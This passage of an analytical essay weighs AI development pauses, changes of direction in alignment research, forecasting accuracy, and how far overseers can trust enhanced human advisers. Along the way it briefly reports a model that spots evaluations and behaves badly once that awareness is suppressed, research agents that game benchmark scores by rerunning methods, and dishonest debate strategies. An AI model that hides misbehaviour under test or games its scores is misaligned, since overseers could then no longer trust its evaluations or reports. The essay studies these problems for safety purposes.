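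The critics are probably right about why Anthropic won't commit to pausing alone. The company's argument that the least careful developers would set the pace applies no matter how clear the evidence is. Even a trial showing that AI greatly helped novices to make viruses would have changed little at ASL-3, because Anthropic had already added that level's protections. Missing evidence better explains why governments and competitors didn't join in, though clear evidence might not have persuaded them either.

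An enhanced researcher could have given Anthropic a more accurate estimate of the risk in 2025, but if an ambiguous trial couldn't persuade competitors to slow down, an opinion they couldn't check would hardly have done better. Advice on a pause has to convince several groups of overseers who distrust one another. Officials in Beijing would have good reason to distrust an American adviser who told them to stop, even if American overseers trusted that adviser completely.

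### Plan A

Some people think governments should arrange a slowdown without waiting for proof. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its *AI 2040* announcement, the project recommends the plan and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of." The plan would also require more openness from AI companies and spread power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

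The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then track down existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would move its chips to data centres that the other could inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to get ready.

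From the early 2030s, the governments would gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the middle of the decade they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Even so, 80,000 Hours describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

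Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't delay superintelligence for 50 years. The main danger is that the agreement would collapse. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and he says the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Training would also become cheaper, until people could build dangerous AI with a few scattered computers that inspectors would never find. A long delay would leave more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented.

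The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself. Such an estimate depends heavily on how quickly training methods become more efficient. These chips are about one sixty-seventh of the total, so training methods would have to become roughly 67 times as efficient for the project to match what all the chips can do today. That is about six doublings, which would take about 12 years if efficiency doubled every two years, or six if it doubled every year. The discovery of a much better method could shorten the time further.

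Governments could check much of this before relying on it. They could hide some of their own chips and see how many the trackers find, and pay engineers to try to fool the monitoring equipment. They could also measure how fast training has become more efficient, although that wouldn't rule out a sudden breakthrough. It would be much harder to check in advance whether guards could safely contain AI systems as clever as the best human researchers, or whether those systems' alignment work was sound.

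The plan also depends on China agreeing. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thinks this is plausible because China has similar worries about AI and is currently behind, so a forced tie would benefit it. An enhanced adviser might be better than ordinary diplomats at judging this claim or designing terms that both sides would keep. But being more intelligent would not tell the adviser what Chinese leaders privately intend, and asking them may be the quickest way to find out whether they would negotiate.

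Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed safely, but people could keep using today's safe systems. This is closer to the stop that Yudkowsky and Soares want before any attempt at human enhancement. Overseers would not have to judge whether they could contain AI systems as capable as human geniuses, but they would have to trust the agreement to last as long as the research took.

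### Slowing down now

Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down is now, and that a careful analysis would probably put it in the past. He thinks superintelligence is too close for anyone to gain much by working out the best date. He says people may still be arguing about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligent model, even inside the company that trains it. If he is right, governments that wait for experts to agree may act too late.

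He would like governments to pursue a long international slowdown, but thinks a last-minute pause of a few months could help too. The training methods that produce aligned AI may be two to ten times slower than the ones that don't, and a company in a race would find it hard to choose them. Even a little pressure from governments could then be enough to change its decision. Companies and researchers could also use the pause to work on safety instead of making models more capable.

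Irving and Karnofsky disagree about whether one company should slow down first. Irving says it would be hard, but thinks that fewer than ten people, mostly heads of AI companies and national leaders, could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed. He thinks a company that took a stand might bring that agreement much closer. He grants that company heads have some reason to insist on acting together, but calls this a very convenient argument for them. Karnofsky expects that some competitors would see a pause as a chance to catch up, and that the company would look deluded and alarmist. He also thinks a company is more credible proposing that everyone slow down when it is in the lead. He can imagine circumstances where pausing alone would be right, but doubts that anyone could define them in advance.

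On the economic cost of a pause, Irving expects that businesses would keep finding better uses for existing models for ten years or more. He admits that more capable models would bring further benefits, but he would give up those benefits for more time to work on safety.

Researchers could test some of these claims by training small models with the slower methods and checking whether they behave better. Economists could measure whether companies that keep using an old model continue to become more productive. Neither result would settle how close superintelligence is or how rivals would react to a company that paused development. An enhanced adviser with better judgment could help most with these questions, though rivals' reactions depend partly on private plans that the adviser wouldn't know either.

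### One pause at the wrong time

Pausing now makes most sense if governments can pause again later. Suppose instead that they can manage only one pause, which will last three years whenever it starts. Suppose also that a year of safety research on models just short of dangerous is worth three years of research on today's models. A pause now is then worth 3 units of research, and one at the last safe moment is worth 9. Let m be the chance that governments miss that moment, and L the harm if they do, in the same units. Waiting is better if

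9(1 − m) − Lm > 3,

which rearranges to

m < 6 / (9 + L).

If L is 10, governments should wait as long as the chance of missing the last safe moment to pause is below about 32%. If L is 50, the limit is about 10%, and if L is 1,000, it is 0.6%. Someone who believes that a mistake would kill everyone should therefore accept a pause that is much too early, unless people can identify that moment with near certainty.

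Researchers can partly check how much more they would learn from later models by looking at how well past findings carried over from one generation to the next. Estimating m and judging how long a pause would hold both take strategic judgment. An enhanced adviser who could recognise the last safe moment would make waiting much more attractive. However, the right date also depends on L, which reflects values as well as facts, so overseers would learn more by asking the adviser for an estimate of m than for a date.

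Governments need much less trust in an adviser to prepare for a pause than to start one. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the work takes months. The same reasoning applies to chip registers and monitoring equipment. If an adviser urged governments to build these, they could test the results themselves, and would lose mainly time and money if the danger never came. They would still need to limit who controlled the equipment, since a system for inspecting data centres could also help someone seize control of them.

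In the earlier example, governments that started preparing now would finish in two years, a year before the evidence appeared, and could then wait for it. Engineers could do much of the technical work without a rival's consent, but negotiators would still have to win that consent before they had clear evidence to show the rival.

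## Decisions to change the direction of alignment research

A company has to decide about a release by a planned date, but no similar deadline forces anyone to reconsider a research programme. Staff keep working on it until somebody reassigns them, so a failing programme can continue for years without anyone deciding that it should.

A change of direction helps only if the new research has time to produce results before dangerous AI arrives. If dangerous AI is five years away and a new programme needs three years to produce anything useful, researchers have two years to find out that the old one is failing. If dangerous AI is only three years away, they would have to switch now. Some recent changes of direction give an idea of how long it can take to recognise that a programme is failing.

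### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. The model represents whatever it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would stand for one recognisable concept. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* made the method popular in October 2023, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on it.

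The team mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they could reconstruct the original activations from a few entries. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make an SAE useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from the team, then tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting requests with harmful intent. They compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. The probe was almost perfect, even when the requests used jailbreaks absent from its training examples. A classifier that used about twenty SAE entries did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and training the SAEs further closed only about half the gap.

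The team announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAE research lower priority, about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its experiment had measured how well SAEs did one task, and Smith and colleagues write that the results did not justify the decision on their own. Their judgment also relied on known flaws in SAEs, negative results elsewhere, and a sense that good uses should have been easier to find if the method were a great advance.

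One of those negative results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results" until they looked hard for a good alternative. But two of the five, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results were not fully independent.

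The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment was weak evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not have produced a better classifier. He also thought that losing to such simple methods should often lower people's hopes for interpretability as a whole. Nanda replied that the classifier result was only one of his reasons, and that his team disagreed about how much weight to give it.

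Later evidence supports the team's decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. So reconstruction quality, which the team had spent so long improving, was a poor guide to whether an SAE had found the true features.

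In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called the team's approach to SAEs a tactical mistake. The team thought it had learned little about its main question in the first six months and would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks. Part of the 17-month lag was therefore avoidable.

### MIRI's turn to public advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, took longer to change course. It began a new, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. More than three years later, in December 2020, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) explained that the work had made less concrete progress than expected. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a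 better plan, and in 2023 it turned to policy and public communication.

Outsiders could check little of this because MIRI kept most of the research private by default, as its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) notes. Even for insiders, the main evidence was a lack of results, which is hard to interpret. Suppose a programme starts with a 30% chance of eventually succeeding, and half of all successful programmes produce no results in their first three years. Three years without results would then lower the chance only to about 18%.

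A commenter on the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, in which MIRI explained its new priorities, objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, which was too few to show that the problem was hopeless. Conceptual progress can also come suddenly. The physicists Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity, but Einstein took the final step.

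MIRI had some observable reasons for choosing advocacy. GPT-4 was more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, which left less time for research. The public also took the danger more seriously than these staff had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. But this evidence could not show whether advocacy would lead governments to stop AI development. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, and chose it because every other plan it knew of seemed worse.

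Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented. She thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that regulators and AI companies needed better technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. Later results could not easily settle this disagreement, because even if governments agreed to a halt, it would be hard to tell how much MIRI had contributed.

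### Irving's bet on theory

Geoffrey Irving left the UK's AI Security Institute for family reasons. He then co-founded Resolution, an organisation based on the judgment that other groups' research leaves gaps. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory, and that experiments on today's models may miss problems that appear only with superintelligence.

One of Irving's reasons comes from an experiment at OpenAI, in which Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know them. She quickly fixed several weaknesses in the rules but got stuck on another. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Irving says researchers still have no good solution.

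Current AI models can't show whether a proposed solution would work for superintelligence, because they become inaccurate after a few turns of debate. Irving hopes to fill such gaps by proving mathematically that a training method succeeds or fails in a simplified model of a superintelligent system. Researchers would still have to judge whether the simplified model was realistic. He accepts that the companies may be right to rely on experiments, and thinks the field should pursue both approaches.

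### Finding out sooner

The DeepMind team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which give quick, objective feedback and are meant to track progress towards the real goal. It tries the simplest methods first. It also aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks, after which researchers look for a proxy task and move on if they can't find one.

The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers altered its activations to suppress this recognition, bad behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. The best method used a direction in the activations found from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

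A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes down that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every carefully planned deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more broadly that the projects that survive this kind of testing are those that score well on a metric, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Proxy tasks are most useful for research that should already work on today's models. They could easily lead a team to abandon slower work that would have produced results later.

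### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents can shorten the evidence lag by running many more experiments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 1 if the strong model reached its full potential.

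Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents had not worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training system.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the study of ten model faults mentioned earlier, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. They set five agents to work on each fault in a small open model. The agents proposed training methods, and each attempt got about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The search lasted up to 48 hours.

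For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents because they could keep the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. A monitoring system flagged 2.4% of the agents' methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance.

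In this setting, researchers can learn within about an hour that a method doesn't work. But people had already chosen the faults and found benchmarks for them. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some faults may also appear only over days of work, so each test would take far longer than half an hour.

### Choosing experiments and choosing programmes

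Every research programme spends some of its time on badly chosen experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently people and AI models choose experiments. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or model being tested chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one processor.

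The study recruited 24 experts and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. A model has a multiplier of 2 if it needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. If computing time were the only limit, the model could do a year of experiments in about five months. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly.

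These tasks give quick and accurate scores, which alignment research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. They also found no truly new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions. Their test does not cover choosing which problems are worth solving.

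Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied something closer to that choice in *TASTE*. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. It was 77% for a final set of 92 pairs with clear differences in score. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs.

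The low initial agreement suggests that overseers who refuse an enhanced researcher's advice on research directions can't count on ordinary experts to guide them well instead. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, and Baig and colleagues had no later results to show which proposals were better. The proposals in their study were also for single projects. Judging a choice between whole programmes would require funding both for years and then trying the results on the systems they were meant for, which don't exist yet.

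### Funding several programmes at once

Overseers who can't tell which programme will work could fund several. Resolution plans to fund six areas: learning theory, complexity theory, scalable oversight (using AI to help supervise AI), the personas that models adopt, the theory of agents, and philosophy. Irving doesn't expect all of them to succeed, but he wants each to have enough people and computing power for a proper attempt.

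In an invented example, overseers have six research programmes but only enough staff for two full teams. With a full team, two of the programmes would each have a 40% chance of success and the other four a 10% chance, independently of one another. The overseers don't know which two are better. They can choose two at random, ask an adviser who does know, or spread the staff across all six, which cuts each programme's chance to a quarter.

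| Arrangement | Chance that at least one programme succeeds |
|---|---|
| Six full teams | 76% |
| Two full teams, chosen by the adviser | 64% |
| Two full teams, chosen at random | 36% |
| Six small teams | 27% |

Overseers with enough staff for six full teams don't need the adviser, but for those with staff for only two, the advice raises the chance of success by 28 percentage points. Short timelines make a staff shortage more likely because training new alignment researchers takes years. AI agents can do some of the missing work, at about $4 an hour in Chen and colleagues' study compared with $150 for a human researcher. But they help most with work whose results can be checked, which is why Irving hopes to use them for theory.

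Funding more programmes also helps less if they are likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose all six depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, but each programme's overall chance of success stays the same. Six full teams would then have a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 48% for the best two alone. The commenter who criticised MIRI's pessimism wanted more people to work from different basic assumptions, which would reduce this problem.

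The evidence from automated research is mixed on whether varied ideas lead to better results. Anthropic's agents made much less progress when they all started from the same place, because they quickly settled on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues, however, found no link between how varied their agents' ideas were and how well the agents did. Variety may matter less when a benchmark immediately shows which ideas work. Overseers choosing between long research programmes don't have such a benchmark, so they have more reason to pursue several different ones.

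### Reversing a change of direction

A change of research direction is usually easier to reverse than a release or a badly timed pause. For example, when Google DeepMind's team shifted away from research on sparse autoencoders, it kept them as a tool and said it could imagine returning to them.

A wrong change of direction mainly wastes time, but short timelines make time scarce. A wasted year is a tenth of the time available if advanced AI is ten years away, but half of it if advanced AI is two years away, and in the second case there may be no chance to switch again. Waiting for better evidence before switching also uses up that time. The loss from waiting is easy to overlook because nobody can count the discoveries a team would have made on a different programme, unlike the sales a company loses by holding back a model.

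Overseers can therefore tolerate more doubt about an adviser's values when changing research direction than when deciding on releases. In the example with two teams, suppose that a divergent adviser would send both to hopeless programmes but do no other harm. The break-even probability of divergence is then 0.28 / 0.64, or about 44%. It would be lower if following the advice meant closing the only programme of its kind and losing its staff, since overseers might not be able to rebuild it in time.

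## How accurate the advice would be and how divergent values could distort it

The example with two research teams assumed an adviser who knew which programmes were better, and the break-even model assumed that a well-meaning adviser is right 80% of the time. Nobody can yet measure how accurate enhanced researchers would be, but psychologists have measured how well experts and intelligent amateurs forecast political events. These events, like the results of strategic decisions about AI, have many causes, and forecasters may wait years to find out whether they were right.

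### Forecasts by political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He followed 284 experts for 20 years and collected more than 82,000 forecasts, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. Tetlock then scored their calibration (whether events they gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and their discrimination (whether they gave higher probabilities to the things that happened than to the things that didn't).

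The experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving each outcome a one-third chance. They were much more accurate than those of a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but less accurate than simple formulas that extrapolated from the recent past. Neither long experience nor forecasting in their own field made the experts noticeably more accurate.

Their style of thinking did make a difference. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and people who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes". The foxes were better on both scores, partly because they changed their minds more readily. When an outcome surprised them, they revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, while the hedgehogs revised theirs by only 19%.

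Few studies have tested forecasts over decades, partly because long-range forecasts are often too vague to be scored, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored some precise forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, also the chance that particular borders would change.

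Each forecast's error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always said 50% would have an average error of 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

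Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they answered quickly, so these results are tentative. But they suggest that expertise can help forecast some things 25 years ahead. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or centrifuges, while a border may move because of a war that nobody planned. Advice about how soon AI companies will reach some capability may be more like a forecast about nuclear weapons, and advice about how a rival government will respond to a pause is probably closer to one about borders.

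### How much intelligence helps

Tetlock's experts were nearly all highly educated, so his study gives little idea of how much intelligence contributes to good forecasts. Later forecasting tournaments measured this directly. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 people who forecast up to 199 world events over two years. One question asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average. Participants could change their forecasts during that time, and they regularly saw their scores.

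Forecasting skill was real and fairly stable. Participants favoured the correct answer on 75% of days, whereas guessing would have done so on 47%. Over the rest of the tournament, the 100 people who had done best on the first 25 questions stayed well ahead of the 100 who had done worst.

Mellers and colleagues also calculated how strongly various measures correlated with accuracy:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
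|---|---|
| How often a person updated forecasts | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent thinking before a forecast | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. That figure understates the importance of intelligence in the general population, because almost everyone in the tournament was clever, and small differences in intelligence can't explain much of the difference in results. Participants averaged 2.10 out of 3 on a short reasoning test, compared with 2.18 for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

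A rough calculation can extend the result beyond the normal range of intelligence. Suppose the forecasters' intelligence averaged one standard deviation above the general population's and varied 60% as much. A person at Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above the population average would then be ten of the forecasters' standard deviations above their average. If accuracy kept rising with intelligence at the same rate, this person would be 2.2 standard deviations more accurate than the average forecaster. The best forecaster in the analysis was about 2.0 standard deviations more accurate than average, and the analysis excluded the top 2%, whom Mellers and colleagues moved into elite teams after the first year.

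On this estimate, an enhanced researcher would be about as good at such forecasts as the best people overseers could already hire. But it assumes that a straight line fitted to ordinary people still holds far beyond all of them, so it could be badly wrong in either direction. Very intelligent people might use methods that nobody in the tournament could have used, or the benefit of intelligence might level off because the remaining errors come from chance.

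Practice also made intelligence less important. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions, but only at 0.10 on the last 50. Nobody has had much practice at deciding when to pause AI development, so the early questions may be a better guide to decisions like that, which could favour enhanced advisers.

Some forecasting skills are partly separate from general intelligence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, partly because it includes real forecasting questions. Sensitivity to base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and skill at revising probabilities both predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. An enhancement programme that selected for IQ might therefore produce advisers who were much better at mathematics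 but only somewhat better at forecasting.

A forecasting tournament also doesn't test much of strategic judgment. The organisers choose the questions and the possible answers, whereas an adviser on AI may have to notice a danger that nobody has asked about. Intelligence could matter more for noticing such dangers than for answering set questions, but we can't confirm this from tournament results.

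### Knowing when one is right

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would be well calibrated even in difficult new fields. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. They argue that if someone can occasionally do this, nothing in nature prevents people from doing it more reliably.

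*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives reasons to doubt that the advice would be accurate. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career finding flaws in people's intuitions, while Gary Klein had studied experts with remarkably good ones, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that skilled intuition requires a situation with reliable clues to what will happen next and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues.

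Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because infected babies look different and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting at the other extreme, where they think there is almost nothing to learn. That looks too strong given the later results on nuclear weapons.

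Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, distinguish expertise from pure reasoning ability because expertise also requires accurate feedback from experience. By this standard, an alignment researcher could develop good intuitions about which training methods work on current models, where results arrive within hours or days, but nobody can practise launching a superintelligence. Greater intelligence would presumably help people learn from fewer examples, but in this case there are none to learn from.

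Kahneman and Klein also found that feeling confident in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Weak clues that all agree can make people very confident, even if the clues merely repeat one another. Ordinary people therefore often can't tell real knowledge from an illusion of it by how it feels.

Intelligence seems to help people catch simple errors. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get it wrong, compared with about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares up to a point, but about half of a very able group still did not make a check that takes a few seconds.

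Einstein was right about general relativity, but he spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics that he never found. Someone reading only about his successes could easily conclude that he knew when he was right.

Benson-Tilsen offers a more modest version of the argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when the danger is concrete and immediate. A person who understands how viruses spread is frightened of a contaminated needle, even though the virus is invisible. He argues that greater understanding could similarly make the dangers of AI feel more real. This is plausible for some mistakes, but greater understanding wouldn't necessarily protect a researcher from a false theory that made the danger seem remote.

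One commenter on the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, doubts that intelligence improves strategic judgment much. He estimates that millions of people are more intelligent than he is, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. But some of those people may understand the risk and prefer to do other things, which weakens his argument.

Studies of people in the normal range of intelligence can't rule out the change that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, because the two have in mind people far more intelligent than anyone studied. But overseers have no good reason to assume that the change would happen. If enhancement made an adviser only moderately better at strategic questions, the break-even probability would be much lower, and the overseers should accept much less risk of value divergence.

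Even an adviser who knew when they were right might be of little help. On a question with few useful clues, they might honestly say that a release is 55% likely to be safe. Overseers would learn that the question was hard, but they would still have to decide whether to go ahead with the release.

An adviser's success at some tasks could also create misplaced confidence in their advice on others. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for the common case of professionals who are skilled at some tasks but unskilled at closely related ones. Financial analysts, for example, may judge a company's prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. An enhanced researcher who had solved ten hard mathematical problems might feel equally sure of their judgment about whether to end a pause, and the overseers might share that confidence.

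### Would enhanced people keep ordinary motives?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect researchers with enhanced intelligence to keep ordinary motives because they would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as other people, and because the most intelligent people alive today have the same basic concern for others as everyone else. The researchers would need only enough intelligence to figure out how to build a safe superintelligence, so their minds would not have to survive being made millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect ordinary conflicts of interest to be manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in an institution with good incentives.

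Those conditions strengthen their argument, but short timelines make the conditions harder to meet. Nobody can observe altruism in an embryo, and there may be no time to enhance an altruistic adult slowly. The argument also covers only modest enhancement. Someone far more intelligent than any living person might develop interests and beliefs that nobody would predict from ordinary experience.

Besides worrying about people's selfishness and hidden thoughts, Millidge argues that developers have much more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. Developers choose what an AI learns from, whereas children look for their own sources of information and often reject what adults try to teach them. Once developers have a model that behaves well, they can copy it exactly. But every enhanced person would be different, and even clones would probably not develop identically, so overseers would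 have to worry about each one.

Choosing genes for kindness as well as intelligence might not solve this. Millidge says that researchers know little about how genes affect the finer details of character, and that there are too few people at the extremes to learn from. He also asks what society would do if a tenth of the enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, since retraining them as developers retrain a model would be impossible or abhorrent.

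His strongest point is that human values change. He thinks people absorb much of their morality from their culture, and that by the standards of most past societies, modern people have become very immoral. Enhanced people's values could diverge from everyone else's in the same way, even if none of them were selfish, and they would probably regard the change as moral progress.

Millidge's comparison is less convincing for a small group of advisers. He has in mind a huge enhanced population that society would gradually come to depend on for its science and economy. A hundred researchers whose employers can dismiss them are less dangerous, even if some are selfish. People also have thousands of years of experience judging other people's character and designing institutions to restrain them. Developers can inspect an AI's inner workings much more closely than a person's, but they don't yet understand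 most of what they see.

Benson-Tilsen, who favours enhancement, collects arguments against it in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He says many of them don't represent his own beliefs, though some give him pause. Several are about groups rather than individuals. If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they might come to share mistakes and stop correcting one another. They might also become overconfident, and ordinary people might trust them too much.

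Collins reports that, among the ordinary experts Tetlock studied, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors tended to cancel out. Errors are less likely to cancel out if enhanced researchers have the same friends and read the same work. Twenty of them who all recommend a release could then provide hardly more evidence than one.

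Benson-Tilsen also suggests that parents who choose a controversial technology for their children may be more reckless or more committed to a cause than most, and might pass these traits on. Children persecuted for being enhanced could grow up bitter or isolated. Other people would also have less experience of dealing with enhanced people, so they might find it harder to tell when one was lying or overconfident.

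His most general argument is that enhancement might increase ability without increasing wisdom. He compares this to a three-year-old who suddenly becomes as strong as an adult, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he replies that judgment and wisdom are difficult mental tasks too, and that even values depend partly on understanding. Greater intelligence should therefore help with all of these, though he doesn't show that it would help as much as with technical work.

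Neither side gives overseers a probability of divergence they can use. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that carefully chosen, modestly enhanced people would not be alien or uniformly hostile. But people with ordinary human motives still disagree about how much risk to take and whose interests to count, and those disagreements may be enough to change their advice.

### How true statements can mislead

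An adviser with divergent values can distort its advice without lying. Overseers might check every statement in a report and find them all correct, yet still reach the conclusion the adviser wanted.

An adviser with divergent values could distort its advice by choosing which options to present. Suppose the overseers would most like to delay a model's release by six weeks for another test, would accept a limited release, and would strongly dislike a full one. An adviser that wants the model out soon carefully compares only the limited and full releases and recommends the limited one, which the overseers choose. That was the better of the two options by the overseers' values, so the decision would count as a success in the adviser's record. The overseers would notice the problem only if someone else thought of the delay.

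Selective emphasis works in a similar way. Suppose an adviser knows ten independent facts about a model. Five of them each double the odds that the model is safe, and the other five each halve them. These effects cancel out, so overseers who start at even odds should stay there. But suppose the adviser reports only four of the reassuring facts and one of the worrying ones. If the overseers don't account for this selection, they will put the odds of safety at 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

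A verification-only rule does not prevent this, because the overseers may have verified all five facts. The rule stops them from relying on the adviser's opinion, but the adviser's opinion has already determined which facts they see.

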